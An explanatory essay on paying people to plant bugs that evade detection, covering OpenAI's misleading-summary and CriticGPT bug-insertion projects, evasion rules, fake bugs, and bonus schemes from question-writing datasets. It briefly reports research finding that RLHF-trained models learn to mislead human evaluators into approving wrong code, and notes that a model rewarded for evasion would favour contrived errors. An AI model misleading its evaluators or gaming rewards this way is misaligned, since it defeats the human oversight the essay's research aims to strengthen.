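# Paying people to write bugs that evade detection, and others to catch them

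## Why pay some people to plant errors and others to find them?

People plant errors to make training and test material for AI systems that look for mistakes. One person, the inserter, adds a flaw to a sound piece of work, such as a short computer program. The catchers, who may be other people or a model, then look for the flaw without knowing where it is. Some projects set an evasion condition, under which the inserter's work counts, or pays more, only if a catcher misses the flaw. AI developers adopted the practice because the way they train chat assistants relies on people to notice mistakes, which is a weakness.

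### What raters miss

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's opinions of a language model's answers to train it. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two steps. First, raters choose which of two answers to the same question they prefer, and developers fit a reward model to many such choices so that it can score a new answer roughly as a rater would. Then the developers tune the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. RLHF is now one of many methods for training a model after it has learned to predict text, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers these methods at book length. Many of them still need someone or something to judge whether an answer is right.

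A rater who overlooks an error rewards the model for making it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect by comparing models before and after RLHF. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage and ten minutes to judge a program. For programs, the share that evaluators approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share that were correct barely changed. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, mistaken approvals rose by 18.3 points. Evaluators could run the code, but a pilot had shown that they relied on a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, and avoided awkward inputs such as very large numbers. Wen and colleagues imitated this habit in training by rewarding the model when its program passed the two simplest tests, so the effect could be larger or smaller under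 another reward.

Short time limits only partly explain why reviewers miss bugs. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's contractors spent a median of about fifty minutes reviewing each piece of code and reported a median of five years' experience with Python, but language models still caught more of the planted bugs. The contractors wrote fewer comments than the models and sometimes did not know the relevant software library, and some of the bugs were hard to find. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) adds that models make subtler mistakes as they become more accurate, which makes the raters' task harder.

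A critic is a language model that developers train to point out errors in an answer. It takes a question and an answer and produces comments, each attached to a particular passage. The case for building one is that verifying a bug in code is easier than finding one, as Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) put it in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. A rater with a good critic's comments can spend time checking them instead of searching for errors.

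Software engineers have since begun using critics in their everyday work. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that AI systems produce more code than people can thoroughly review. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that a model reviews every internal pull request (a proposed change to shared code) at OpenAI and that over 80% of developers' reactions are positive. Those reactions show that developers like the comments, but a count of the bugs the model finds or misses would be stronger evidence of how well it works.

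### Why ordinary answers teach a critic so little

McAleese and colleagues explain the problems with the simplest way to train a critic, which is to collect ordinary model answers, generate several critiques of each, and pay raters to rank the critiques. Many answers contain no severe flaw, so there is little for a good critique to find. When an answer does have a flaw, nobody has a full list of its flaws, and a rater who missed the problem will not mark down a critique that missed it too. A critique may also make an obscure claim, such as how a little-used library treats an empty file, that the rater cannot quickly check. Raters are then swayed by style and can rank a well-phrased critique above a correct one.

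Developers could instead use flaws that people have already found in real answers. These bugs are natural, and the person who found one can describe it. But a rater noticed every one of them, and McAleese and colleagues point out that such bugs are typically easier for people to spot. A critic meant to help with the errors raters miss needs practice on harder ones. In mathematics, developers can at least sort solutions into right and wrong by checking them against a known final answer, but an open-ended request for code usually doesn't come with one.

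The person who plants a flaw knows what is wrong with the work and writes a reference description of it, which raters can later compare with any critique. They also start from a model's answer, so the surrounding code resembles the code the critic will review in use, whereas code from an old collection of other people's bugs might not.

### One bug from insertion to catch

An invented example shows the steps. A user asks a model for a Python function that averages every run of neighbouring values in a list, and the model gives a correct answer:

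```python
def moving_average(values, window):
    """Return the mean of every run of `window` neighbouring values."""
    averages = []
    for start in range(len(values) - window + 1):
        averages.append(sum(values[start:start + window]) / window)
    return averages
```

The list [2, 4, 6, 8] has three runs of two neighbours, and with a window of 2 the function returns [3.0, 5.0, 7.0]. The `+ 1` matters because `range(n)` in Python counts from 0 to n − 1. The inserter deletes it:

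```python
    for start in range(len(values) - window):
```

This is an off-by-one error, in which a loop or an index is wrong by a single step. The loop now runs twice, and the function returns [3.0, 5.0]. Nothing crashes and the returned values are right, so a reader who is not counting may miss the error. The inserter then writes the reference description as if they had found the bug in a code review. They explain that the loop stops one step early, so the average of the last run is missing, and that for [2, 4, 6, 8] with a window of 2 the result should end in 7.0.

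The catchers see the user's request and the altered function. Suppose they produce three comments. The first is that a window of 0 causes a division by zero, which is true but minor. The second is that the slice `values[start:start + window]` drops the last value of every run, which is false, because the slice holds exactly `window` values. The third is that the final run never gets an average. A hurried rater without the description might well prefer the second comment, since it sounds precise and takes some thought to refute. With the description, the rater only has to check whether each comment identifies the missing final run, and the third is the only one that does.

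At OpenAI, the person who inserted a bug also compared critiques of the code, since they could easily tell when a critique had caught it. McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed more often on whether a critique included the reference bug than on vaguer matters, such as whether it was comprehensive. Raters also agreed more often on which of two critiques was better when the code had a planted bug with a description than when it was a low-rated answer from ordinary ChatGPT data. The two sets of code differ in other ways too, so the description may not be the only reason for the higher agreement.

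The same method works outside programming. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) offers flawed solutions with experts' notes on the nature of each error, and the approach to its most heavily revised dataset resembles OpenAI's. In *Tampered ML* (2026), Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues had a language model plant one flaw in the plan of a machine-learning study, typically by changing about 2% of the text. The models under test had to choose between the sound plan and the altered one without seeing the description of the flaw. To separate luck from understanding, the researchers took the cases in which a model chose correctly in only one of the two orders of presentation, and had another model compare the first model's stated reasons with that description. Among the more capable models, over 86% of those correct choices were based on the planted flaw.

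### Inserters, catchers and checkers

A checker also has to verify that the planted flaw really is a flaw. The checker may be a third person, a test, or a fixed procedure. The averaging function is easy to check by running both versions on [2, 4, 6, 8] and comparing the results with the user's request.

One person can sometimes do two of these jobs, as OpenAI's inserters did when they rated critiques of their own bugs. But nobody can search blind for a flaw they placed themselves, so someone else has to look for it to measure how hard it is to find. The measure is the catch rate, the share of attempts in which catchers find a given flaw. Saunders and colleagues measured this for text summaries. They asked labelers to write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw and to record the critique that would expose it. Other labelers, with no time limit and no help from a model, found the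 intended flaw 27% of the time (±5 points).

A project can attach an evasion condition to the inserter's work in three ways:

- **A condition for accepting the work.** The inserter shows the altered function to a critic and, if the critic reports the missing run, goes back and tries another bug. OpenAI asked for something like this in its 2024 project, enforced it loosely, and reported no bonus for evasion.
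- **A cash bonus.** An inserter might earn a flat fee for each real bug and two dollars more for every catcher who misses it (the figures are invented). Wen and colleagues paid bonuses on the other side of the table: their programming evaluators earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one.
- **Points in a game.** In Code Defenders, a web game that teaches software testing, attackers edit a program to create faulty versions, or mutants, and defenders write tests to expose them. *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* (2024) describes the rules. An attacker scores when a mutant survives.

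An inserter whose attempt fails has to redo the work without pay in the first arrangement, misses the extra payment in the second, and loses only points in a game.

### Obvious bugs, fake bugs and trick errors

An inserter who is paid a flat fee whether or not the bug is caught has little reason to look for a subtle flaw. Deleting the function's last line takes no thought and earns as much as deleting the `+ 1`. Even conscientious inserters cannot easily judge how visible a bug is to others, because they already know where it is.

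In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had a language model insert errors into correct solutions, mainly to mathematics problems, without requiring that the errors evade detection. The errors were simplistic and repetitive, mostly arithmetic slips and mixed-up variables. A critic trained on them scored 49.0% on a test of whether its corrections were right, down from 53.0% before the training. The model inserting the errors was not paid, so this result is better evidence of which errors are easy to produce than of how pay affects the work. For people, the best evidence comes from McAleese and colleagues, who asked contractors to verify that a critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The bugs became noticeably subtler to both the researchers and the critics, though McAleese and colleagues did not quantify the change.

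The drawback of the condition is that the records don't show why a catcher missed a bug. The bug may be subtle, it may not be there, or it may be one that no reasonable reader would have found.

A fake bug, which programmers would call an equivalent change, is an edit that does no harm. An inserter could rewrite the loop as `range(len(values) - (window - 1))`, which looks like tampering but gives the same number of steps. A catcher is right to report nothing, but a careless rule for rewarding evasion would still pay the inserter. Players of Code Defenders create such edits, called equivalent mutants, on purpose and by accident. The game therefore lets a defender challenge a suspicious mutant, and the University of Washington's *In-class exercise* on the game explains that the attacker must then produce a test that exposes the fault or give up points.

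Fakes accumulate even if every inserter is honest. Suppose 10 of 100 planted bugs are fake by accident and catchers find 70% of the 90 real ones. They miss 27 real bugs and all 10 fakes, so a project that keeps only the missed bugs has a collection that is 27% fake, up from 10%. Ebadian and colleagues report a similar pattern. Human reviewers judged 93% of the flaws valid when at least two of three strong models had picked the sound plan in both orders, but only 66% when none had. The gap is wide, though each item had only one reviewer, and the flaws not judged valid include doubtful cases as well as clear failures.

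A trick error, by contrast, does real damage and is hard to find, but learning to detect it teaches a critic little about the errors in ordinary answers. For example, an inserter could type the name `averages` in one place with a Cyrillic "а", which looks identical to the Latin letter on most screens. The function then fails the first time anyone runs it, and a human reader can study the code for an hour without seeing why. Programmers and language models seldom make that mistake unprompted.

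A less obvious way to earn the reward is to exploit ambiguity in the user's request. The user never specified what should happen when the window is longer than the list, so the inserter can make the function raise an error in that case, call the change a bug, and collect the reward when catchers let it pass. Similarly, for most of the flaws that Ebadian and colleagues' reviewers did not accept as valid, the reviewers agreed that the edit changed the experiment, but not that it made the experiment clearly worse.

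## How did OpenAI collect flaws meant to escape notice?

OpenAI has described two projects in which people planted flaws that they hoped others would miss. In 2022, its labelers wrote misleading summaries of short texts. They had to guess how visible their flaws were, and OpenAI checked afterwards by showing the summaries to other people. For the 2024 project, its contractors put bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and they could try each bug on a critic before handing it in.

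### Misleading summaries in 2022

The task was to answer a question about a passage, such as a short story or an encyclopedia article, in a paragraph or less. Labelers wrote both the questions and the answers. For some questions, the same labeler wrote an honest answer and a misleading one. Saunders and colleagues asked for misleading answers that were clearly wrong but would take readers a long time to recognise as wrong. An answer could contradict a part of the passage that was hard to find or only implied, or leave out an important detail that was easy to overlook. The flaw was meant to be severe either way. The labeler then wrote a critique that would expose the flaw, usually only one per answer, and this critique served as the reference description.

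The published samples vary widely in subtlety. In one passage, Israeli soldiers come for the father of a girl named Yafa, and the misleading answer replaces him with her mother. In an answer about Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs, the labeler replaced "the police service" with "the judges" and rated the flaw minor. In an answer about the Isle of Man Treasury, the labeler deleted a closing sentence about the Treasury's almost fifty responsibilities and rated the omission major. Two of the ten sampled misleading answers are just "No answer", although the passage discussed the topic.

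Reviewers without help noticed the swapped parent and the blank answers. The reviewer without help missed the flaw involving the judges, but a reviewer who saw a model's comments caught it. Neither reviewer noticed that the sentence about the fifty responsibilities was missing, though many readers would not consider that a flaw. Saunders and colleagues drew these ten cases only from questions where the model's comments had been useful, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how common crude flaws were in the whole collection.

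To measure how often people noticed the flaws, the researchers gave each question to six labelers who had not seen the passage. Three worked without help, one reviewing the honest answer, one the misleading answer and one an answer written by a model. The other three reviewed the same answers with up to eight model-written critiques to help them. The researchers told all six labelers to write as many different critiques as they could and to take enough time to cover every possible critique at least 90% of the time, but to read only as much of the passage as they needed. The passages were long, at 2,048 to 3,840 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), because the researchers expected help to matter more with longer texts.

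The model's critiques raised the rate at which reviewers caught the intended flaw from 27% to 45%, each with a standard error of 5 points. If the two figures are independent, the 18-point gap is about two and a half times its own standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The person who wrote the misleading answer decided whether a reviewer's critique covered the flaw.

The planted flaws showed whether the help was useful, which a count of critiques could not. A labeler who sees eight suggestions may accept some that are wrong, and this would raise the count even if the help were useless, but it would not help the labeler find a particular flaw that somebody else planted. The writers of the misleading answers also judged all the other critiques, and they considered 73% valid when reviewers worked without help and 71% when they had it. With help, the number of valid critiques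 per answer rose from 0.62 to 0.96.

Reviewers without help found, on average, fewer than one valid problem per answer, though every answer contained at least one. The task was not especially hard. In OpenAI's post about the project, Leike, Wu and Yeh note that people understand such summaries well and need only about ten minutes to evaluate one. Reviewers probably missed some flaws because they read only the part of the passage that seemed relevant, so they could not notice when an answer omitted a detail from another part. The 27% therefore reflects both how subtle the flaws were and how thorough the reviewers were, and the experiment does not separate the two.

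### From summaries to code

Jan Leike worked on both projects and, between them, gave a talk on the idea that connects them. The talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023), described a problem with testing whether AI can help people evaluate AI. The test tasks should come from real use and be too hard for people to judge alone, but the researchers should also know the right verdict. Such tasks are rare because nobody can easily supply the right verdict for a hard task.

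Leike recommended a trick that he credited to Saunders. Researchers take a real answer and have someone add a flaw, so they know that the altered version is worse. They then show an evaluator either the original or the altered version, with or without help, and see whether the evaluator finds the flaw. The flaws need to be hard for people to detect. Leike suggested that an AI system could plant them, or that people could plant them and the researchers could discard any that other people found.

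The 2022 project had not discarded any of its planted flaws. An audience member asked whether its results implied that these flaws were less subtle than those in the model's own summaries. Leike answered that people had also planted flaws that were not difficult to find. Another questioner worried that any edit might leave statistical traces, which would let a catcher recognise tampering without understanding what was wrong. Leike agreed that removing such traces could be quite difficult and said it was an open question how much they would matter in practice.

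OpenAI's next project responded to both problems. Its contractors tested each bug while they were still writing it, though on a model rather than on other people. To look for traces of editing, McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether code had been altered. Small models did poorly, which suggests that the bugs had no obvious signature, but performance improved steadily with model size. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time, so they were evidently responding to something other than what the classifier had learned.

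### Tampering with ChatGPT's code

The code came from real requests in the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues kept answers in which at least half of the lines were Python, took the largest block of code from each, and discarded the surrounding text. Most of the programs were short. From there, a contractor's task went as follows:

1. The contractor edited the code to introduce one or more subtle bugs.
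2. For each bug, the contractor wrote an explanation as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code.
3. The contractor used a critic to check the bug. OpenAI asked them to confirm that the critic missed it in at least one of three samples, meaning three separately generated critiques of the same code.
4. The contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code. Three came from models, and the fourth was the contractor's own explanation from step 2, which the researchers called the gold critique.

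In the comparison, the contractor rated from 1 to 7 whether each critique had pointed out the planted bug. The contractor also answered questions about whether the critique had missed any other severe problem, whether it contained trivial complaints or invented problems, how concise it was, and how good it was relative to the others, then explained the ratings in writing. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors typically rated their own critiques higher than independent raters did.

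In step 3, a contractor working on the averaging function from the earlier example might delete the `+ 1` and ask the critic for three critiques. Suppose two of them identify the missing average for the last run, and the third identifies only the division by zero caused by a window of 0. The bug would pass because one of the three critiques missed it.

OpenAI did not strictly enforce the rule against bugs that the critic caught every time, so some may have entered the collection, although the bugs as a whole became noticeably subtler. Data collection ran for several months, during which OpenAI updated the contractors' critic twice. Contractors wrote much of the training data while working against ChatGPT, and much of it while working against an early version of CriticGPT, the critic that the project was building. The researchers merged everything into one training set, so the bugs in it had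 not all passed the same check, and CriticGPT might have caught some that ChatGPT missed.

OpenAI also came to rely more on planted flaws. Saunders and colleagues used the misleading summaries to test whether a critic's help was useful. In the 2024 project, tampered code made up the large majority of the critic's training data and was also used in one of the main tests.

### How much does the one-in-three rule filter out?

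If each critique has a probability *p* of catching a particular bug, all three catch it with probability *p*³. The bug passes in every other case, so its chance of passing is 1 − *p*³. A stricter rule could require all three critiques to miss the bug, which would lower that chance to (1 − *p*)³.

| Chance that one critique catches the bug | Bug passes if at least one of three misses it | Bug passes if all three miss it |
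|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97.3% | 34.3% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 27.1% | 0.1% |

A bug that the critic catches 80% of the time still has almost a 50% chance of passing under OpenAI's rule, even though most people would call it obvious to that critic. Under the stricter rule, its chance of passing would be less than 1%.

The percentages apply to a single bug with its own value of *p*, not to a critic's average over many bugs. A critic might catch 80% of bugs overall because it always catches four out of five and never catches the fifth. Then only 20% of the bugs would pass, and all of them would be bugs the critic never catches.

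Retrying weakens the rule further. If an inserter asks for a second set of three critiques after failing with the first, a bug with *p* = 80% passes with probability 1 − *p*⁶, or 73.8%. A third set raises this to 86.6%. The inserter has the same 86.6% chance of getting a bug accepted by trying three different bugs with the same *p*, once each. The rule is supposed to encourage inserters to replace bugs that fail, but an inserter who learns nothing from the failures will still usually have a bug accepted by the third attempt. The published procedure gives no limit on retries.

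Even a weak filter can make a large collection of bugs harder to catch. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each critique catches 30% of 100 hard bugs and 90% of 100 easy ones, and that a bug passes if at least one of three critiques misses it. If the critiques are independent, about 97 of the hard bugs and 27 of the easy ones pass, so the share of hard bugs rises from 50% to 78%. The contractors may also have learned from the check, because seeing three critiques in a row describe their bug would show them that it was not subtle. This could explain why the bugs became noticeably subtler under a loosely enforced rule, but McAleese and colleagues did not test the explanation.

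A stricter rule would also have raised the share of fake bugs in the collection, because fake bugs pass any test of evasion and fewer real ones would. Suppose 10 of 100 planted bugs are fake, the critic never reports a fake one, and each critique independently has a 50% chance of catching each of the 90 real ones. OpenAI's rule, which required only one of three critiques to miss a bug, would keep about 79 real bugs and all 10 fakes, so 11% of the collection would be fake. If all three critiques had to miss, only about 11 real bugs would remain with the 10 fakes, and the fake share would be 47%. A project with a strict evasion condition therefore needs a much better checker to remove fake bugs.

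McAleese and colleagues found that a critique is more likely to catch a bug when it makes more claims, though longer critiques also contain more invented problems and trivial complaints. So a critic that makes only two comments per program will miss many ordinary bugs, and an inserter working against it will get those bugs accepted without making them subtle.

### How people did as catchers

The rule only required a bug to get past a model, not a human reader. To find out how well people caught such bugs, OpenAI had contractors from the same pool review code that someone else had tampered with. They spent about fifty minutes on each review and could run the code, consult reference manuals and turn down tasks. They declined only 4%, mostly because the request was not in English or the task was broken. Even ChatGPT, which had no special training as a critic, caught substantially more of the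 planted bugs than the contractors did.

McAleese and colleagues attribute most of the gap to short reviews, missing knowledge and the difficulty of some bugs, in that order of importance.

If reviewers missed bugs mainly because their reviews were brief, they may have found many of those bugs had they kept looking. The 2022 results on summaries suggest the same, since reviewers who were given a list of suggested critiques wrote more critiques and found more of the planted flaws. A project that counts a bug as subtle whenever a human reviewer misses it is therefore partly measuring how soon reviewers stop looking.

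McAleese and colleagues describe their reviewers as a representative sample of the experienced contractors who worked on ChatGPT and CriticGPT. They think it is surely possible to find people who would beat the models.

### What is known about the pay

In both projects, OpenAI asked contractors for flaws that would escape notice, but neither paper reports any pay that depended on a flaw going unnoticed. Saunders and colleagues say that OpenAI paid their contractors by the hour, but they don't give the rate. McAleese and colleagues say that OpenAI paid contractors to insert bugs and review code, but they don't say how much or whether the pay was by the hour or by the task.

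Hourly pay gives an inserter time to look for a subtle flaw, since they are paid for the whole search, but like a flat fee, it does not reward them for finding one. If the 2024 contractors were also paid by the hour, replacing a bug that the critic had caught took effort but did not reduce their income.

OpenAI also checked the contractors' work, which gave them another reason to take care. In 2022 it gave about 5% of tasks to ten labelers each, compared their rankings, and looked at how often other labelers found fault with each person's answers. In 2024 a more experienced contractor reviewed a random selection of the critique comparisons, covering 14% of the median contractor's tasks. These checks could reveal careless work, but they did not reward anyone for writing a bug that was especially hard to find.

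Press reports give some idea of what other OpenAI contractors earned. Techzine, citing NBC, reported that people who labeled data for ChatGPT earned as little as $15 an hour, without benefits. beSpacific's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT*, citing Business Insider, reported that freelancers on a project about specialised occupations earned at least $50 an hour. Neither report covers people who planted bugs, so the 2024 inserters' pay could fall inside or outside that range.

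Reports also differ on how skilled the coding contractors were. Semafor's *OpenAI has hired an army of contractors to make basic coding obsolete*, from January 2023, reports that OpenAI and other companies typically hired people without computer science degrees or advanced coding knowledge. The reviewers in the 2024 project reported a median of five years' experience with Python. Both can be true, because people can have years of experience without advanced training, and the two groups may not have been the same. Skill matters to the design because inserters can only plant bugs they understand.

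### After 2024

When OpenAI announced CriticGPT in June 2024, it said it was starting to build critics like CriticGPT into its labeling work and planned to scale up the research. It did not say whether contractors would keep planting bugs. A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no account, from OpenAI or anyone else, of people planting flaws that had to evade detection in order to train or test a critic. Companies may still do this without publishing it.

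The closest later projects lack either paid people inserting the errors or a requirement to get those errors past a catcher. For *FindTheFlaws*, experts validated the errors, but nobody had to get them past a catcher. *FindTheFlaws* suggests adversarial training as future work, so that the errors would resemble those of AI systems trying to avoid detection. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), language models rather than paid people inserted one controlled type of error at a time into critiques that people had written. McAleese and colleagues had called training models to do the tampering a natural next step.

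Outsiders can examine the flaws from only one of OpenAI's two projects. Saunders and colleagues released the misleading summaries with the intended critiques. McAleese and colleagues kept the tampered code private because it came from data used to train the production version of ChatGPT, so outsiders can't count how many of those bugs met the one-in-three rule or check how many were real.

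## Which payment rules make a hard but fair error the most profitable?

If a bonus depends only on how many catchers miss an error, and grows with that number, contrived errors earn the most. Hard but fair errors earn the most when the bonus also requires someone to find the error, either the same catchers after some effort or a second group with more time. Most of the evidence on real payments comes from projects in which people wrote difficult questions, claims and puzzles instead of bugs. The writers in these projects are like the inserters, and the people or models who try to answer are like the catchers. An item is fair if it has one right answer that a careful person can reach.

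### How three bugs pay under different rules

In this invented example, an inserter can plant one of three bugs. Catchers find the obvious bug 90% of the time, the subtle one 40% and the contrived one 5%. The project pays the inserter a bonus of $10 times the share of catchers who miss the bug. The obvious bug earns $1.00, the subtle one $6.00 and the contrived one $9.50, so an inserter who wants the money will plant the contrived bug. The arithmetic is the same if the inserter is a model and the bonus is its training reward.

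The project could add a validity check and pay nothing for a bug that fails it. If the obvious and subtle bugs always pass, the contrived bug earns, on average, $9.50 times its chance of passing. The subtle bug, at $6.00, becomes the better choice only if the checker rejects more than about 37% of contrived bugs (1 − 6 ÷ 9.5). That would be hard, because many contrived bugs, such as the look-alike Cyrillic letter, do break the program.

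A different rule pays the bug's writer only when a catcher finds the bug, in proportion to the effort the catcher needed. Suppose successful catchers use 10% of the available time on the obvious bug, 60% on the subtle bug and 90% on the contrived one. The subtle bug then earns 60% of $10, or $6.00, when someone finds it. That happens 40% of the time, so it averages $2.40. The contrived bug earns $9.00 when someone finds it, but that happens only 5% of the time, so it averages $0.45.

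| Average bonus | Obvious bug | Subtle bug | Contrived bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 × share of catchers who miss it | $1.00 | $6.00 | $9.50 |
| Same, but the contrived bug passes a validity check 80% of the time | $1.00 | $6.00 | $7.60 |
| Same, but the contrived bug passes a validity check 50% of the time | $1.00 | $6.00 | $4.75 |
| $10 × catcher's effort, paid only if the catcher finds it | $0.90 | $2.40 | $0.45 |

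The effort rule favours bugs of medium difficulty because it multiplies the catch rate by the effort needed, and one usually falls as the other rises. If the effort needed equalled the share of catchers who miss the bug, the average bonus would be $10 × *c* × (1 − *c*), where *c* is the catch rate. This peaks at $2.50, when the catch rate is 50%. A project that wants to pay more can raise the $10 without changing which bug pays best.

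The rule doesn't measure whether a bug is contrived. It pays little for the contrived bug in the example only because catchers almost never find it. A contrived bug that 40% of catchers found after using 90% of their time would earn $3.60, more than the subtle bug.

Inserters may also care more about hourly earnings than about the bonus for each bug. If the obvious bug takes five minutes to write and the subtle bug takes thirty, the effort rule pays $10.80 an hour for obvious bugs and $4.80 an hour for subtle ones. A project can keep inserters from favoring obvious bugs by limiting how many bugs each inserter may submit, or by paying nothing for bugs that catchers find almost immediately.

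### Paying writers only when the catcher succeeds

*Fool Me Twice* (Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues, 2021), an online game played by recruited Google employees, used a version of the effort rule. A writer received a random Wikipedia page, wrote a true or false claim based on it, and highlighted the evidence. Another player, the voter, then saw two claims and had to pick the false one. The voter could win up to 120 points, but that number fell as time passed and each time the voter asked for a piece of evidence.

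If the voter chose correctly, the voter kept the remaining points and the writer received the rest. For example, a voter who answered with 80 points left kept those 80, and the writer received the other 40. If the voter chose wrongly, neither scored from the vote, even though the instructions told writers to fool players who were judging quickly or without evidence. The most profitable claim was therefore one that a voter got right only after a long look at the evidence. Writers also earned points when voters liked their claims, which gave them a reason to make the claims interesting as well as difficult.

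Voters chose wrongly 20.4% of the time. Eisenschlos and colleagues searched for claims that players consistently solved without evidence and found none. To find claims that were too hard, they added five imaginary votes to each claim's record, four right and one wrong, then examined every claim with less than half its votes right. Of these 25 claims, three were incorrect. A claim needed at least four more wrong votes than right ones to be examined, so this test would have missed a bad claim that few people had voted on.

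The researchers also read fifty claims that both people and models had got wrong. Two were mislabelled and two lacked necessary evidence, but the researchers did not fault the other 46. Most of these required working out the order of events, drawing an inference or recognising a paraphrase. A few were more doubtful. About 8% relied on matters where the sources themselves disagree. One claim that the paper presents as true is that a retired baseball player became a top executive of a real estate company, but in the quoted evidence he became vice president of a bank.

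Because voters had only two options, an unfair claim could still earn more than a fair one. Suppose nobody can settle a claim, and the voter uses up 110 points before guessing. The writer receives 110 points half the time, for an average of 55. A fair claim that 80% of voters get right after using 60 points earns an average of 48. Voters can protect themselves by guessing early, and Eisenschlos and colleagues argue that writers do better with claims that are difficult but fair. Their rule should work better for bugs, since a catcher who has to say where the bug is and what it does can't succeed by guessing between two options.

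### Requiring that other people can solve it

A project can also make the bonus for evasion depend on whether other people solve the item. *WinoGAViL* (Bitton, Bitton-Guetta and colleagues, 2022) did this with a word game. A writer saw 5 to 12 images, chose 2 to 5 of them, and gave a one-word cue that linked them. Three people and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, tried to guess which images the writer had chosen. In one example, the cue for three images was "pogonophile", a lover of beards.

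The score for a guess was the number of correctly chosen images divided by the number of different images that either the writer or the guesser had chosen. For "pogonophile", the model found one of the three images and picked two wrong ones. That made five different images in all, so the model scored 20% and the writer scored 80% for fooling it. The writer received a bonus only if the three people averaged at least 80%, and its size then depended on how badly the model had done:

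| Writer's score for fooling the model | Bonus for the cue |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | None |
| 50% to below 60% | $0.03 |
| 60% to below 67% | $0.07 |
| 67% to below 80% | $0.18 |
| 80% or more | $0.27 |

The requirement that people be able to solve the puzzle was strict. If a writer chose two images and one of the three solvers got one of them wrong, the solvers' average fell to 78%, below the 80% standard, and the writer lost the whole bonus. About 60% of the 5,982 puzzles that workers wrote met the standard. The rest were too hard or too vague for people, even though the writers knew such puzzles would earn no bonus.

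Bitton and colleagues kept only the puzzles that met the standard and gave a sample of them to new solvers. These solvers scored 90% on puzzles with 10 or 12 images and 92% on those with 5 or 6, while the best model scored 52% and 55%. People scored high partly because the researchers had selected solvable puzzles. The models' low scores are stronger evidence, because the researchers kept puzzles whether or not they had fooled CLIP.

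Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, used two groups of people instead of people and a model. They wanted multiple-choice questions about long passages, averaging about 5,000 tokens, that nobody could answer by skimming. Writers received $12.50 for ten questions about a passage, plus $1.20 for each question that met three conditions:

- Most careful readers chose the writer's intended answer.
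- Most careful readers considered the question answerable and unambiguous.
- Most hurried readers got it wrong.

Three or five careful readers read the whole passage and answered without a time limit. Five hurried readers saw the question and the options first, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the passage and another 5 seconds to choose. Hurried readers earned $0.20 for each correct answer, and careful readers earned $0.50 when both their answer and their verdict on the question's clarity matched the majority. Without such payments, a writer could earn the bonus just because the hurried readers didn't try. To check that they were trying, the researchers mixed in questions that a quick search could answer, and hurried readers got 83.8% of them right.

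On average, 4.2 of every ten questions earned the bonus, and writers made about $21 an hour. Pang and colleagues kept 88.4% of the questions. Half of those were hard, meaning that most of the hurried readers had answered them wrong. They then gave a sample to new careful readers, whose majority answer was correct for 93.5% of all questions and 89.1% of the hard ones. Individual readers judged hard questions answerable and unambiguous 92.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for easy ones. The hard questions were therefore slightly less clear, but most seem to have been fair.

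Among the three invented bugs, these conditions strongly favour the subtle one. Suppose hurried reviewers find the obvious, subtle and contrived bugs at the original rates of 90%, 40% and 5%, and careful reviewers find them at rates of 99%, 85% and 10%. The project pays a $10 bonus if at least three of five hurried reviewers miss the bug and at least two of three careful reviewers find it. If the reviewers work independently, the average bonus is $0.09 for the obvious bug, $6.41 for the subtle bug and $0.28 for the contrived one.

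The result changes if the contrived bug is the look-alike letter and the careful reviewers can run the program. They might then find the bug 95% of the time, which would raise its average bonus to $9.92. The conditions exclude bugs that careful people cannot find, but they still allow bugs that only a saboteur would write.

GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, relies on a gap in knowledge instead of a gap in time. Its questions should be ones that experts in the subject answer correctly and non-experts get wrong. The equivalent for code would be a bug that regular users of a software library notice and other programmers miss. OpenAI's reviewers missed some bugs for this reason, so this difficulty is realistic. The danger is that inserters would search for obscure facts about rarely used libraries.

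### Bonuses that leave out fairness or difficulty

Some projects have paid bonuses for evasion alone. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues paid workers $0.75 to write five questions about a short passage. Workers assigned to compete against a model received another $0.15 for each question it answered incorrectly, so fooling it five times doubled their pay. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (2022) describes a similar arrangement that paid $2.00 for each question and another $1.00 if the question fooled the model.

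Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check about 20% of the questions after each batch. If at least 20% of a writer's checked questions were faulty, the researchers discarded all of that writer's work. This protected the dataset, but a faulty question that fooled the model still qualified for the $0.15. A few workers wrote questions about the passage's form instead of its content, despite explicit instructions not to. One worker asked for the number in the passage that was one digit less than the largest number in it. The checks removed most such questions, but some reached the final data.

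A bonus for fairness alone causes the opposite problem, because it makes the obvious bug the safest of the three invented bugs to write. In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (2021), workers read a text and wrote statements that were definitely correct, maybe correct or definitely incorrect. They received a $5.00 bonus in each round if they had completed more than 25 tasks and other workers had validated at least 95% of their examples. They earned nothing extra for writing harder examples, and doing so could put the bonus at risk, since people disagree about them more often. The small difference in clarity between QuALITY's hard and easy questions could matter to a writer close to the 95% threshold.

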